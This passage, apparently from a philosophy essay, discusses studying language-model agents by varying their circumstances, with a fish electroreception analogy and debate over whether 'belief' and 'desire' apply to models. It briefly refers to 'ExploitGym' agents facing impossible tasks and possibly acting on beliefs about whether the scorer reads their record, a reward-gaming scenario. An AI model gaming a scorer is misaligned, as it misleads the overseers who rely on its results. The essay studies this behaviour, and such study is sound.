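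Friedman and Duede would rather study how a model behaves as its circumstances change. They suggest varying its training and standing instructions, the wording and purpose of the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can access. They count tool use as behaviour, along with the text a model produces. For the ExploitGym agents, researchers could compare behaviour on possible and impossible tasks, and the behaviour of agents that had read the message board with that of agents that had not.

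Friedman and Duede support this with an example from biology. Some fish produce a weak electric field and sense objects by how they distort it. When two such fish meet, they change their signals to avoid jamming each other. Researchers had mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only when they watched fish hunting that signals covering a small part of the body came from prey, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede think people who look inside language models are likely to miss things for the same reason.

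They also think researchers could do most of this work without deciding whether models have mental states. That may be so, but there are endless ways to alter an agent's circumstances, and researchers would still need some idea of which to try. Telling the agent that the scorer doesn't read its record, for example, is an obvious change to try only if we suspect the agent believes the scorer does read it. Belief-desire psychology is useful here as a source of experiments, whatever we decide to call the states it describes.

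Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that language models are so unlike the minds we know that there is no fact about whether "belief" and "desire" apply to them. We would then have to choose how to extend the words, much as Schwitzgebel expects people to do with robots. Stich's case of Mrs T suggests that even humans can be borderline cases.

This objection does not affect the predictions in the table. An agent will either submit its string or keep searching, and an investigator can find out which without settling what "wants" means. The objection matters more in ethics. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that, on one important view, a being can be harmed if it has desires that others can frustrate. If there is no fact about whether an agent has desires, then on that view there may be no fact about whether shutting it down halfway through a task harms it, and further tests of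 its behaviour will not change that.
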